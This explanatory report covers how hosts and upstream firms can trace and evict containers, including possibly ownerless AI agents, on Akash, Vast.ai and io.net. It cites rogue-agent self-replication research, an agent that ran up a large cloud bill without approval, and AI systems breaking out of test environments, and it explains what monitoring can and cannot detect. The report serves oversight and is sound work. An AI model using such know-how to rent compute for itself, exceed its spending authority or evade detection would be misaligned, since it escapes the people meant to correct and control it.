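# Who can evict a workload from a decentralized GPU marketplace

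## How these marketplaces rent out GPUs, and what counts as eviction

A decentralized GPU marketplace is an online service through which people rent computing power on strangers' machines. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the computing for training and running AI models. The machines belong to many unrelated owners, some with a data centre and some with a PC at home. The marketplace matches owners with renters and provides the software and means of payment, whereas a conventional cloud company such as Amazon Web Services owns its machines and deals with customers directly. Akash, io.net and Vast.ai are all marketplaces of this kind, but they differ a great deal in how much a central company controls.

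The host is the person or firm whose machine runs the workload. Akash calls the host a "provider", and io.net calls it a "supplier" or "worker". The tenant is the customer. A marketplace may recognize a tenant by an account, or only by a wallet address, the string of characters that identifies a cryptocurrency wallet. The tenant usually runs a container on the host's machine. A container is a packaged program that is separated from the machine's other programs but shares their operating system. The tenant names an image, the stored copy of the package, and the host's machine downloads and starts it. One machine can run containers for several tenants at once.

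Most of these rentals are ordinary business, but sometimes somebody needs a container removed, for instance because it is attacking other computers or running an AI agent that nobody will take responsibility for. With a conventional cloud, the complaint goes to one company, which owns the machine, knows the customer and sends the bill. A marketplace divides those powers among several parties, and who can evict a workload depends largely on how it divides them.

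### One rental on Akash

Akash runs its market on a blockchain, a publicly readable ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a tenant begins a rental with a file that lists the containers to run, the processors, memory and GPUs they need, and the highest price the tenant will accept. The tenant then submits a "deployment" to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar. The blockchain assigns the deployment a number, places the deposit in escrow and opens an order, which is a public request for offers that stays open for about five minutes.

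Each host runs software that watches the blockchain for these orders and bids on them automatically. According to Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service*, the software compares the order with the host's published attributes, such as region and GPU model, then checks that the machine has enough free capacity and reserves it. It does not check the image. It then calculates a price using a formula or script the host has chosen, and submits a bid with a deposit of 0.5 AKT, the network's own token. Bids usually arrive within 30 seconds to two minutes.

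The tenant picks one, and the blockchain records a lease, which is the rental contract between the tenant and the host. The lease sets a price per block. A block is a batch of entries added to the ledger roughly every six seconds.

The tenant does not tell the host what to run until this point. The instructions are in a file called the manifest, which lists the container images, their settings and the credentials for downloading any private images. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, the tenant sends the manifest directly to the host over an encrypted connection, and the blockchain does not store it. By default, the host's software waits five minutes for the manifest, according to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*, and closes the lease if none arrives, so that an absent tenant cannot tie up the hardware. When a manifest arrives, the software checks that the file is well formed,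 that the resources and price match the lease, and that any web address the tenant wants is available. These checks do not cover what the program is for. The machine then downloads the images and starts the containers, which typically takes 30 to 60 seconds.

If the tenant accepts a bid immediately, these figures add up to between one and just over three minutes from order to running program. From then on, the escrow account pays the host at every block. The rental ends when the tenant closes it, the deposit runs out, or the host closes the lease, which Akash Network describes as rare.

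The order of these steps matters more for eviction than any of the individual numbers, because a host commits its hardware and enters a contract before it can know what software it has agreed to run. Akash Network's guide for hosts, *Provider Lease Management*, includes a script that closes leases whose images the host does not want. It describes this method as suboptimal, partly because the image stays unknown until the host has bid and the tenant has accepted. A host therefore cannot reject a program based on its image before the lease is agreed, and can only remove it afterwards.

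Akash's technical pages deserve more trust on the manifest than its promotional *Architectural Overview*, which describes it as a public, signed document on the blockchain that anyone can verify before a lease exists. If the overview were right, an outsider could search the ledger for a suspect image, and every host could screen orders in advance. The technical pages are more credible because they describe what the software does at each step. Also, if hosts could see the image before a lease, they would hardly need a script that closes unwanted leases afterwards. The overview's examples (minimum hardware, region and maximum price) fit the order better than the manifest.

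A host that checked the first manifest and found nothing wrong may still end up running different software under the same lease. The tenant can switch to a new version of the image, alter its settings or change the command that starts it. The blockchain then records a new hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the file, while the host receives the revised manifest and the containers restart after about 10 to 30 seconds.

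No step in the sequence requires a person. Akash's current command-line tool carries out the whole sequence with one command, according to Akash Network's *Deploy with akt*, and can accept the cheapest bid automatically and report each step in a form that another program can read. To authorize a rental, a tenant can sign with the key to its own wallet, which must hold enough money for the deposit and fees, or use an account with credits on the Console, Akash's web front-end. Both methods give access to the same hosts, but there is an account-holder for a complainant to ask about only if the tenant used the Console.

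### How Vast.ai and io.net differ

Vast.ai is a marketplace run by a company that acts as the intermediary between hosts and tenants. A host installs Vast.ai's software and sets a price and an end date for the machine's availability. A tenant finds the offer through the company's website or command-line tool and creates an "instance", the running container. Each rental is a separate contract on the offer's terms, and the host cannot later shorten it or raise the price.

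Hosts and tenants on Vast.ai know very little about each other. For their review *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented a test machine in Czechia and could only guess at its operator by looking up the network address, because Vast.ai discloses only a host's country and an identifying number. Vast.ai also has no established process for hosts to message tenants. Tenants rent almost exclusively containers, and they pay the company by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase or Crypto.com. Anyone trying to trace a container, from either the host's or the tenant's side, therefore soon arrives at Vast.ai.

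Hosts do even less on io.net. In its guide for suppliers, *IO Worker Development Principles*, the company promises that a supplier need only add a GPU, after which io.net manages the "technical orchestration", which means assigning jobs to machines and running them. The software that does this, called the control plane, belongs to io.net, as do the customer accounts and the billing. The GPUs belong to other people, whom the company pays partly in its own cryptocurrency. "Decentralized" therefore describes who owns the hardware on io.net, but is a poor description of who controls what runs on it.

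| | Akash | Vast.ai | io.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the tenant's account | No company, if the tenant uses its own wallet; the Console's operator, if it uses the Console | Vast.ai | io.net |
| Who starts and stops containers | The host's software, following the tenant's manifest | Vast.ai's software on the host's machine, following requests made through the company | io.net's control plane |
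| Who holds the money | An escrow account on the blockchain, which pays the host at every block | Vast.ai, which charges the tenant and pays the host | io.net, which charges the tenant and pays the host |

Someone with a complaint about a container on Vast.ai or io.net has an obvious company to contact, though the company may not act. On Akash, the host can act most directly, but the host may be anything from a data centre with staff on duty to one person who is asleep when the complaint arrives.

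### Three results that an eviction may or may not achieve

Eviction means ending a tenant's running container against the tenant's will. A person who asks for it usually wants the program to stop, the rental contract to end, and the tenant not to return. Each of these can happen without the others, and different people can make each one happen.

A container can stop running without its rental contract ending. Vast.ai sells a cheaper kind of rental, called interruptible, in which tenants bid against one another for the same machine. The highest bidder's container runs, while the others pause but keep their contracts until their bids become the highest. A paused container looks terminated from the outside, but it may start again within the hour.

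Eviction is more complicated on Akash. When a host closes its bid, the container stops and the lease closes, so the tenant pays that host nothing further. But the deployment, which is the tenant's original request, is only paused, and Akash Network states explicitly that only the tenant can close it. Its documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the unspent deposit. According to the guide to the deployment lifecycle, the deposit returns to the tenant when the host closes the lease, but according to the instructions for hosts, it stays in escrow until the tenant closes the deployment. Either way, the money remains the tenant's and can eventually pay for another rental.

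The contract can also end while the container keeps running. Akash Network calls this a "dangling deployment". The blockchain shows a closed lease, but a communication failure kept the instruction from reaching the host's machine, so the program is still there. The reverse also happens, when the ledger shows an open lease but no program is running. Akash Network considers both uncommon and gives hosts a script to find and clear them. The public ledger is the easiest place for an outsider to check whether an eviction worked. A closed lease there is good evidence that the contract has ended, but it doesn't prove that the program has stopped. Confirming that requires checking the machine or the network traffic that prompted the complaint.

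Akash hosts can ordinarily cause the first two results at will and without warning. The exception is a lease with a reclamation window, which is a notice period that Akash added for hosts who plan maintenance or retire hardware, according to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*. Akash Network's *Operations*, a guide to hosts' day-to-day tasks, lists closing leases and blocking particular images alongside tracking earnings.

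Preventing a new rental is much harder, because it depends on recognizing the tenant. A company that holds accounts can close one, then check new accounts for the same payment card or person. An Akash host can refuse a wallet address only on its own machines. Every other host's software keeps bidding, and the tenant could be running somewhere else a few minutes later. So an Akash host may fully carry out an eviction, and the complainant may still face the same program at a new address.

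### Agents without owners

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it act, for example by running commands, using websites or making payments. Nearly every agent has an owner, a person or firm that started it and has to deal with the consequences. An ownerless agent runs and pays for itself, and no person or firm directs it or is answerable for it.

Both halves of that definition matter, because an agent that nobody is directing can still have an owner. In May 2026 somebody asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network, and the agent started five large Amazon servers for a job that a machine costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that no human approved the servers, and that the charges reached $6,531.30 within 24 hours. Nobody was directing the agent in any useful sense, but the bill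 went to its operator, who appealed to the community for donations before Amazon reduced the sum to $1,894. Amazon had a customer it could charge and, if necessary, cut off, which the host of an ownerless agent does not have.

Some developers aim to build agents that come close to having no owner. Hu and colleagues (2025), quoted in the essay *Ode to tunnel vision*, use the term "self-sovereign" for an agent that holds its own cryptographic keys and makes decisions without human intervention. The best-known attempt to have such an agent pay for its own computer is Automaton, an open-source program from the Conway project. Conway Research defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator and ceases to exist if it cannot pay. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the program checks its wallet regularly, cuts its spending when the balance is low and halts when it reaches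 zero.

Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, claimed in February 2026 that thousands of these agents were already running and that some had used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. This is a founder's account of his own product, and nobody else appears to have counted. The agents run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen buys the servers. An automaton there has a known operator who can switch the machine off, so even a truly unsupervised one would be a simpler case than the same program on a stranger's GPU found through Akash.

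A few years ago, it was unclear whether agents could rent servers at all. METR (2024), a research organization that evaluates AI models, analysed how "rogue" agents might multiply outside anyone's control and found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale. Its researchers had expected that an agent without legal standing would struggle to get GPUs, but changed their minds after listing ways it could do so. They did not test this in trials. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran trials with RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into smaller tasks. The models of that spring could rent machines from cloud companies, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies of themselves that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since, and a tenant with its own wallet does not face an identity check on Akash.

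On 25 March 2026 io.net launched Agent Compute, which lets an AI agent find a GPU, rent it, run a job and release it without human help. The company's announcement, published in The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), describes an early-access service for developers, who can cap what their agents spend. According to BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), agents pay in stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, with no login and no identity check. If so, io.net would know much less about who its tenants are. But the claim about identity checks needs better support, because BlockEden.xyz is a vendor writing about another company's product, and in its announcement io.net promises only to spare customers the lengthy sign-up of the large clouds.

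Payment is no longer much of an obstacle either. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new 40-member body had begun work on x402, a standard contributed by Coinbase that lets software pay for things as part of an ordinary web request. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that regulators who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not foresee software that completes transactions without a human, or tokens that buy computing power for AI. The evidence that an agent can rent and pay for a server is strong, but much of it concerns agents whose owners gave them the money and the permission.

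No ownerless agent is publicly known to have run on Akash, io.net or Vast.ai. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) sorted recent incidents by type and concluded that full escape remained hypothetical, although AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments.

However, the absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it might seem, because an agent that pays from its own wallet leaves the same entries on Akash's ledger as a student renting a GPU, and the host has no routine reason to ask which it is serving. An agent whose owner is hiding also looks the same as an agent with no owner, so a complainant will seldom be able to tell which it is before acting. The difference doesn't affect stopping the container, but it matters afterwards, because a warning or lawsuit can still deter a hidden owner, but nobody would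 receive it if the agent had no owner.

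## Finding the machine a workload runs on and whom to notify

A person who wants a container removed rarely knows which machine it runs on. They may have an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) from a server log, the web address of a service the container runs, or the address of a wallet that has paid for it. On Akash, an outsider can find the host from any of these, though some make it easier than others. Vast.ai and io.net publish much less, so the complainant usually has to ask the company or the machine's internet provider.

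### Tracing a container on Akash

A wallet address is the best starting point, because Akash's leases are public. Anyone can query the blockchain for a wallet's deployments and their leases, as Akash Network's *Queries and Transactions* explains. Each lease lists the tenant's wallet, the deployment's number, the host's wallet and whether the lease is still active. The complainant can then look up the host's wallet in the Console's directory of hosts, which requires no account. This works only for wallets on Akash's own blockchain, so a wallet that an agent uses on another network will not appear in any lease.

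A workload's web address can also identify its host. When a container offers a service to the public, the host's software generates an address for it, usually a random string followed by the host's domain. A tenant can use its own domain instead, but Akash Network's *How to Use a Custom Domain with Your Akash Deployment* tells tenants to point that domain at the host's, and anyone can look up where a domain points. If a company such as Cloudflare relays the traffic, the lookup leads to that company, and the complainant has to start there.

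One host's paperwork shows the whole route. In November 2023 ourlink (2023) asked Akash to audit a host called ValidatorNode, in a public request on the software site GitHub titled *[Provider Audit] provider.validatornode.com*. The Akash reviewer tested a container at this address:

`d4stsgbmupd57efiqmet15jk9g.ingress.validatornode.com`

Removing the random string and the word "ingress", which marks the entry point for tenants' traffic, leaves the domain validatornode.com. That matches a host at `provider.validatornode.com`. The request includes the host's wallet address, a contact email and a Discord handle, so a complainant could write to that person.

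The reviewer's tests from inside the container also identified the host's upstream provider. They returned the network number AS20473 and a location in Piscataway, New Jersey. One test labelled the network Choopa, while another gave The Constant Company and Vultr, so it is safer to search by number than by name. An outsider could find the same network by looking up the domain's IP address. Neither method needs the host's cooperation, but this is a favourable case because ValidatorNode published its details to get an audit.

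The web address alone does not identify which of the host's tenants is responsible, and the public list of the host's active leases does not include their web addresses. The host can identify the tenant because its software stores the tenant's wallet and deployment number with each hostname, according to Akash Network's *Hostname Operator*. A complaint should therefore quote the full address, including the random string, which is the part that identifies the tenant.

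Identifying a host from an IP address takes more work, because the Console's directory gives a location based on each host's IP address but omits the address itself. A complainant can look up the IP address behind each host's domain and search for a match. A match is good evidence that the host is the right one, but a missing match is only weak evidence against a host, since one with several machines may send traffic from an address that its domain does not point to.

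Tenants generally share the host's IP address unless they pay for their own, so the host will need the exact time of the incident to work out who was responsible. The time also matters when the tenant had its own address, because that address may since have passed to somebody else. Akash Network, for example, reserves a leased address only while the lease is open, unless the tenant moves it to a new lease.

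Several wallets can register the same host, for instance when an operator changes wallets and never removes the old ones. In May 2026, *fix(provider): resolve bids from sibling wallets at a shared hostUri* (baktun14, 2026) described a host with three wallets, only one of which appeared in the Console's directory. A lease with either of the other two would have seemed to belong to no listed host. The proposed fix was still a draft in June. A complainant who finds no match in the directory can look up the host's wallet on the blockchain, then compare the host's web address with those in the directory.

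### What a host's record is worth

The host writes most of its own record in a configuration file on its machine. Akash Network's *Provider Attributes* lists the fields a host is supposed to fill in, and Akash Network's *Provider Audit* adds more for hosts that want an official audit.

| Field | Source | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The host | Every host, on paper; an audited host's email must work |
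| Region | The host | Every host, on paper |
| Organization, website, Discord name | The host | Audited hosts only |
| Country and city | The host | Audited hosts only |
| Data centre or cloud firm | The host | Audited hosts only |
| Internet provider | The host | Audited hosts only |
| Country based on IP address | The Console | Nobody; the Console works it out |

A host can evidently operate without the contact details that the rules require. Akash Network's documentation for its public directory includes a sample record from February 2026 for an unaudited host with one consumer GPU. The host was online and had been up for 95% of the previous month, but its record had no name, email or website. The only attribute it had filled in was the one that marks it as an Akash host. A complainant's only leads would be the host's domain, the IP address behind it and the country, which the Console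 listed as the United States.

Even a complete record can be wrong. ValidatorNode's record listed a type of storage that the reviewer found it did not offer. That mistake was harmless, but a host could as easily enter the wrong city or an email address that nobody reads. The country is the easiest entry to check, because the directory shows the country the host entered beside the one based on its IP address. Akash Network's *AEP 86*, a proposal for verifying hosts, would add a contact channel that someone has checked.

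### What outsiders can see on Vast.ai and io.net

The data-centre numbers on Vast.ai let a tenant tell that two machines are in the same building, but not who runs it. When Nanos and colleagues looked up their Czech test machine, the result suggested either E-Infra or Zoner Cloud, which are different organizations, even though they had access to the machine as paying tenants. An outsider who had the machine's IP address could get about as far, but might not realize that the machine was on Vast.ai.

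Only Vast.ai can connect the machine to a host's account, the host's account to a tenant, and the tenant to a payment. It may also be able to tell where the tenant connected from, as its *Privacy Policy* notes that an IP address can reveal a website user's internet provider and approximate location. That would help find a hidden owner, but if the workload is an agent with no owner, the IP address might lead only to another rented server.

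io.net publishes more about its machines, but little that helps to trace one. Its guide *Workers* describes a public list of every connected device, where anyone can see whether a machine is active, whether someone has hired it, how long it has been running and what processors it has. A page for each device adds its location, its connection quality and the amount of data it has sent. The guide mentions neither an IP address nor any contact for the owner. Someone who already suspected a particular machine could watch whether it was still on hire. Someone with only an IP address could narrow the list by location, but would still have to ask io.net which machine it was.

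A wallet address is of little use to outsiders on either marketplace, since neither records its rentals on a public ledger as Akash does. The company may be able to match the wallet to a payment, so the address still belongs in the complaint.

### The firms above the host

Every IP address belongs to a block that some organization controls, and public registers list that organization and usually a contact for abuse reports. The organization may be a cloud firm that rents the host its server, a data centre where the host keeps its own hardware, or the internet provider of someone with GPUs at home. A complainant can find it from the IP address alone, without knowing that a marketplace is involved.

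Akamai, which owns the cloud service formerly called Linode, takes reports of malware, phishing, network abuse and other violations through web forms. On one form, Akamai accepts up to 25 IP addresses and asks how the person reporting knows that the activity came from its network. Log entries with exact times would show this, and the host will need them later.

Akamai also warns that it may pass a report's details to the customer concerned. For a marketplace machine, that customer is normally the host, so Akamai can reach a host whose public record has no email. But the host might forward the report to its tenant. On one form, Akamai promises to withhold the personal details of whoever files the report, but its general warning doesn't include that promise, so it is wise to leave out anything the tenant should not see.

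The organization listed in the register does not always run the building that houses the machine. IPXO, for example, supplies IP addresses. It expects customers to deal with abuse reports immediately and reserves the right to suspend their service if they do not (*How to report abuse*). A complainant may therefore be able to write to two firms above the host, and either could take the machine off the internet.

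### How Hetzner removed a thousand Solana validators

The best-known example of an upstream firm acting against a decentralized network involved the Solana blockchain. Computers called validators keep Solana's ledger, and each validator's vote is weighted by its stake, the amount of Solana's currency pledged to it. In 2022 many validators ran on servers rented from Hetzner, a large German hosting company.

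On 2 November 2022 Hetzner blocked server access for validators on the Solana blockchain. More than 1,000 validators, holding 22% of the network's stake, went offline, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. Hetzner's terms prohibited cryptocurrency activity, and the company had already been considering action against operators on Ethereum, another blockchain. Validators said they had received letters telling them to remove the software if they wanted to continue, according to ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers*.

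ForkLog also quotes a Google Cloud developer's estimate that Hetzner had hosted 40% of Solana's validators. Google Cloud competes with Hetzner, but the estimate is plausible. The Solana Foundation (2023) counted just over 2,400 block-producing validators four months later, and 1,000 is about 40% of that. Hetzner's share of the stake was half as large, so its validators must have held less stake than average.

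Hetzner removed a large part of a decentralized network without asking anyone's permission, but the network kept running. According to the Solana Foundation, the validators went offline within hours, nearly all of them were back at other data centres within a few days, and almost all of the stake had returned within a few weeks. The Block, which has less interest than the Foundation in making the network look resilient, found no sign of an outage on the day.

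### Does this carry over to GPU hosts?

The same method works on any host that rents its server. Akash's examples for the "hosting provider" field include Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, OVH and Hetzner, and ValidatorNode ran on Vultr. Any of these firms could shut out a host as Hetzner shut out the validators.

But one firm probably could not remove so large a share of GPU hosts, because Solana is unusually concentrated. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) compared how 15 blockchains are spread across network operators and put Solana among the more concentrated, three years after the Hetzner episode. No comparable count seems to exist for GPU marketplaces. The closest substitute is *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a survey of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running AI language models on one's own machine. The servers were on 4,465 networks. Alibaba had the largest share at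 8.02%, followed by Hetzner at 6.05%, and the top ten together had 42.1%.

Both studies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every network's share and equals 1 if one network has everything. The index was 0.0243 for the Ollama servers, about the same as for 41 networks of equal size. Hetzner's estimated 40% of Solana's validators would alone have contributed 0.16, more than six times as much. The comparison is rough, because an Ollama server need not be on any marketplace, and marketplace hosts could be more concentrated than the Ollama servers.

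Some GPU hosts don't use a hosting company. A log in Akash Network's *Provider Maintenance, Logs, and Troubleshooting* shows a host in Dallas in April 2025 with eight RTX 4090 GPUs, a location type of "home" and Pavlov Media as its internet provider. A complaint about a workload on that host would have to go to Pavlov Media, which could cut the connection but would presumably be reluctant to disconnect a home over one tenant's container.

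For someone who wants one container gone, the share of the market matters much less than whether the firm above that particular host will act, which depends partly on its contract with the host. Hetzner's *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* now prohibits mining cryptocurrency, scanning other people's networks and faking the source of traffic. It does not list renting containers to strangers or running an AI agent. Under those rules, Hetzner has a clear reason to act on a complaint that a container is scanning networks, but no reason to act on a complaint that it belongs to an ownerless agent.

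An upstream block is also much less precise than anything the host can do, because the cloud firm or internet provider can cut off a server or an IP address but normally can't single out one tenant's container. Three of the Dallas host's eight GPUs were in use when it wrote the log, and disconnecting the machine would have interrupted all that work. The container might also keep running offline, although it could no longer attack anyone or pay for anything.

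Solana's validators took days to return because their operators had to find new servers and set them up. A GPU host that owns its hardware might take longer, since it would have to move the machines or find another connection. Its tenants could rent from another host in the meantime.

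## What a host can see of a tenant's container

A host that receives a complaint has to work out which tenant is responsible and what that tenant is running. It can usually do both, because an ordinary container hides almost nothing from whoever controls the machine it runs on. It is much harder to tell whether anyone is accountable for the program.

### Why a container hides so little from the machine's owner

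All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can see and use. On Linux, the kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. A program in one container therefore can't list another container's processes or read its files. But the machine's owner administers the kernel that enforces these limits, and can see a tenant's program as an ordinary process and the tenant's files in a folder on the disk.

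In its *Security FAQ*, Vast.ai assures tenants that they can reach only their own data, but warns that protection from hosts "varies significantly" between data centres and individuals. It advises tenants to encrypt sensitive files and to keep passwords and keys off the rented machine, which suggests that hosts can read what is stored there.

A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, would put another layer between the owner and the tenant's workload. The owner could still read the virtual machine's memory unless the hardware encrypts it, because that memory is part of the host's memory.

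### What the owner can look at

The table lists kinds of inspection from least to most intrusive. The tools are standard on Linux machines with NVIDIA GPUs.

| What the host inspects | Usual tool | What it could reveal about an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPU load and power draw | `nvidia-smi` | Whether a model is probably running, and when it is busy |
| Network traffic | `tcpdump`, or a firewall's records | Which services the agent contacts, how often, and how much it sends |
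| Image name and start-up settings | `kubectl` on Akash; `docker inspect` on a machine that uses Docker | Which agent program or model the tenant chose |
| Logs | `kubectl logs` or `docker logs` | Tasks, errors and payments, if the program records them |
| Processes | `ps`, or a kernel tracing tool | The commands the agent runs |
| Files | The container's folder on the host's disk | The model, the agent's instructions and notes, and perhaps its wallet keys |
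| Memory | A debugger or memory dump | The text the agent is working on, and any keys in use |

A host can learn more from GPU load and power draw together than from either alone. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded both on an NVIDIA L40S. Training a model drew 349 watts, with the GPU's processing units 100% busy. A program that imitated a cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts, twice as much as an idle card, while the load reading stayed at 0%. A host that checked only the load would have thought the card was idle. An agent that runs its own model would probably show bursts of load as the model decides on each step and pauses while a command runs or a web page loads, a pattern much like that of a chatbot with a single user.

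Encryption usually prevents the host from reading network traffic, but the host still sees the IP address at the other end and often the domain name the container looked up. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rated connections to the companies that serve the most capable models as the most reliable sign of an agent operating outside human control. But a tenant that rents a GPU may well be running the agent's model on it. The agent then has no need to connect to those companies, and the host can see only its other traffic, for instance to websites, code repositories or a blockchain.

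The image name and settings are the natural place to start on Akash, because they lead to both the program and the tenant. Akash Network's *Lease Management* gives hosts these two commands:

```
kubectl --namespace lease get manifests --show-labels
kubectl --namespace lease get manifest <manifest-name> --output yaml
```

The first lists the manifests on the host's machines, with labels that include each tenant's wallet and deployment number. The host can match these to a lease on the blockchain. The second prints one manifest in full. Its settings may include the address of a model service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) treats such an address, on its own, as evidence of an agent. A general-purpose image reveals much less, since the tenant can install the actual program after the container starts.

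Logs can be very informative because many agent programs record each step they take, but the tenant decides what its program writes down. Process records are harder for a tenant to influence. According to Bollinger and colleagues, kernel tracing tools can record an agent's commands and file access even if the agent alters its own logs. They say outside investigators can't get this evidence because it requires privileged access to the machine, which the host already has. The host may need to check more than once, because when Canale and Soulis scanned a computer for an agent that worked only intermittently, about one scan in three found it.

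Files and memory would reveal the most. A language model takes up gigabytes of disk space and usually has a recognizable file name, and the agent's instructions may be in a text file beside it. Vast.ai's marketing post *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) says that deleting an instance deletes its data, but stopping it leaves the data on the disk. A complainant who may need evidence later should therefore ask for it to be preserved before anyone deletes the instance.

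io.net gives its suppliers a dashboard that covers only the least intrusive part of all this. As described in *Worker Details*, it shows much the same traffic and uptime figures as io.net's public pages, along with a list of jobs and their status. A supplier who relies on the dashboard will learn that a job is running, but probably not what the job is for.

### Recognizing a workload without opening it

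A host can try to infer what a tenant is doing from the GPU's behaviour or the pattern of network traffic, without reading the tenant's files. Researchers have made a good deal of progress on this since 2025, though mostly for other purposes. Much of the work on GPUs is meant to help governments check that a company isn't secretly training large AI models. In that case the machine's owner is the suspect and might forge the readings. A marketplace host is monitoring someone else, so it can trust its own readings unless the tenant has broken out of the container.

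*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a host's situation, and one of its two suspects is a cloud tenant. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that NVIDIA's software already provides, including load, memory use, power and temperature. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. They then built a classifier, a program that sorts training from all other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. The classifier did worst when the people disguising the training knew how an earlier version worked, catching between 43% and 87% of training whose disguise it had not seen before.

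Measuring the current in the power cable gives similar results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. All the recordings came from one GPU, so it is unclear how well the method would work on others.

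Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything unlike it raised an alarm. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method needs the machine's operator to declare work in advance, which marketplace tenants don't do. If the false-alarm rate held, which a single alarm can't establish, a host would also get nearly three false alarms a day from every GPU it monitored.

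These three studies could help a host determine whether a tenant is training a model. An ownerless agent would more likely be running an already trained model, which puts it in the same category as any customer running a chatbot.

Network traffic reveals more detail. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of AI agents during 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, then tested whether 13 existing classifiers could recognize the malicious runs. The classifiers had only the sizes, timing and direction of the packets, plus some header data with the addresses masked. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but labeling every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven of the classifiers caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better ones, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

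Several classifiers caught nearly every attack on a website but missed every case of writing malicious code. The attacks consist of unusual traffic, whereas writing malicious code looks like writing any other code. A host can therefore confirm a complaint about attacks on other computers much more easily than one about what an agent is writing.

Li and colleagues also removed the agents' calls to outside models, which leaves roughly what a host would see if the model ran on the rented GPU. Eight classifiers then sorted the agents' tasks into five kinds, with accuracies between 39% and 63%. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right about a third of the time. The remaining traffic therefore carries some information about what an agent is doing, but not enough to identify the task reliably.

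Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that agents using the same model can be told apart, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They hosted one small open-weight model on their own server and used it to run teams of agents on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between agents and model with up to 90.7% accuracy. In a separate test on 60,000 exchanges, it was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering. In both tests it chose from a list of known possibilities after training on examples of each, but a host has no such list for the programs that tenants might run.

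### Could any of this pick out an ownerless agent?

None of these studies tested whether a host can distinguish an ownerless agent from an ordinary customer. Li and colleagues recorded only agents carrying out tasks that researchers had set. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified which of 50 known agents somebody was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect). But they used the traffic between a user and an agent, which an agent without a user wouldn't produce.

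Better classifiers may not solve the problem either. Canale and Soulis describe a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves exactly like an AI agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that looks only at behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. They tested this on a Windows workstation with 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads. Two detection rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, while their own detector, which also checked which service a program was connected to, flagged none. The test was small, but the argument doesn't depend on its size.

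A host may be unable to tell an ownerless agent from one that has an owner. Suppose a student rents a GPU, starts an agent with an open-weight model, gives it a week's work and goes on holiday. On another machine, the same program is using the same model for the same task, but it rented the GPU itself and nobody will ever collect the results. The load, traffic, image and processes could all be identical. Checking which services the two programs contact wouldn't help either, because the difference is whether a person is responsible for the program, which isn't a property of the machine.

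Real cases would rarely match so neatly, and a host that looked inside might find clues. A wallet key and code that pays the rent from that wallet would show that the agent can pay for itself, but not that nobody is directing it, since an owner may have supplied both the money and the code. Instructions to earn enough to stay online would more strongly suggest that the agent is on its own, but somebody must have written them, or at least started the program that did, and that person might still be in charge.

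Evidence that an agent has an owner is easier to find than evidence that it has none. If somebody regularly logs in from a home internet connection and changes the agent's instructions, the agent very probably has an owner. A month without a login is much weaker evidence that it has none, because many ordinary jobs run unattended. After 14 expert interviews, Bollinger and colleagues similarly found that a rogue agent's use of computing power is difficult to tell from legitimate automated activity.

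A complaint to a host, like one to the firm above it, is stronger if it concerns what the program does, because the host may be able to confirm that from its traffic records.

### One agent among 10,000 rentals

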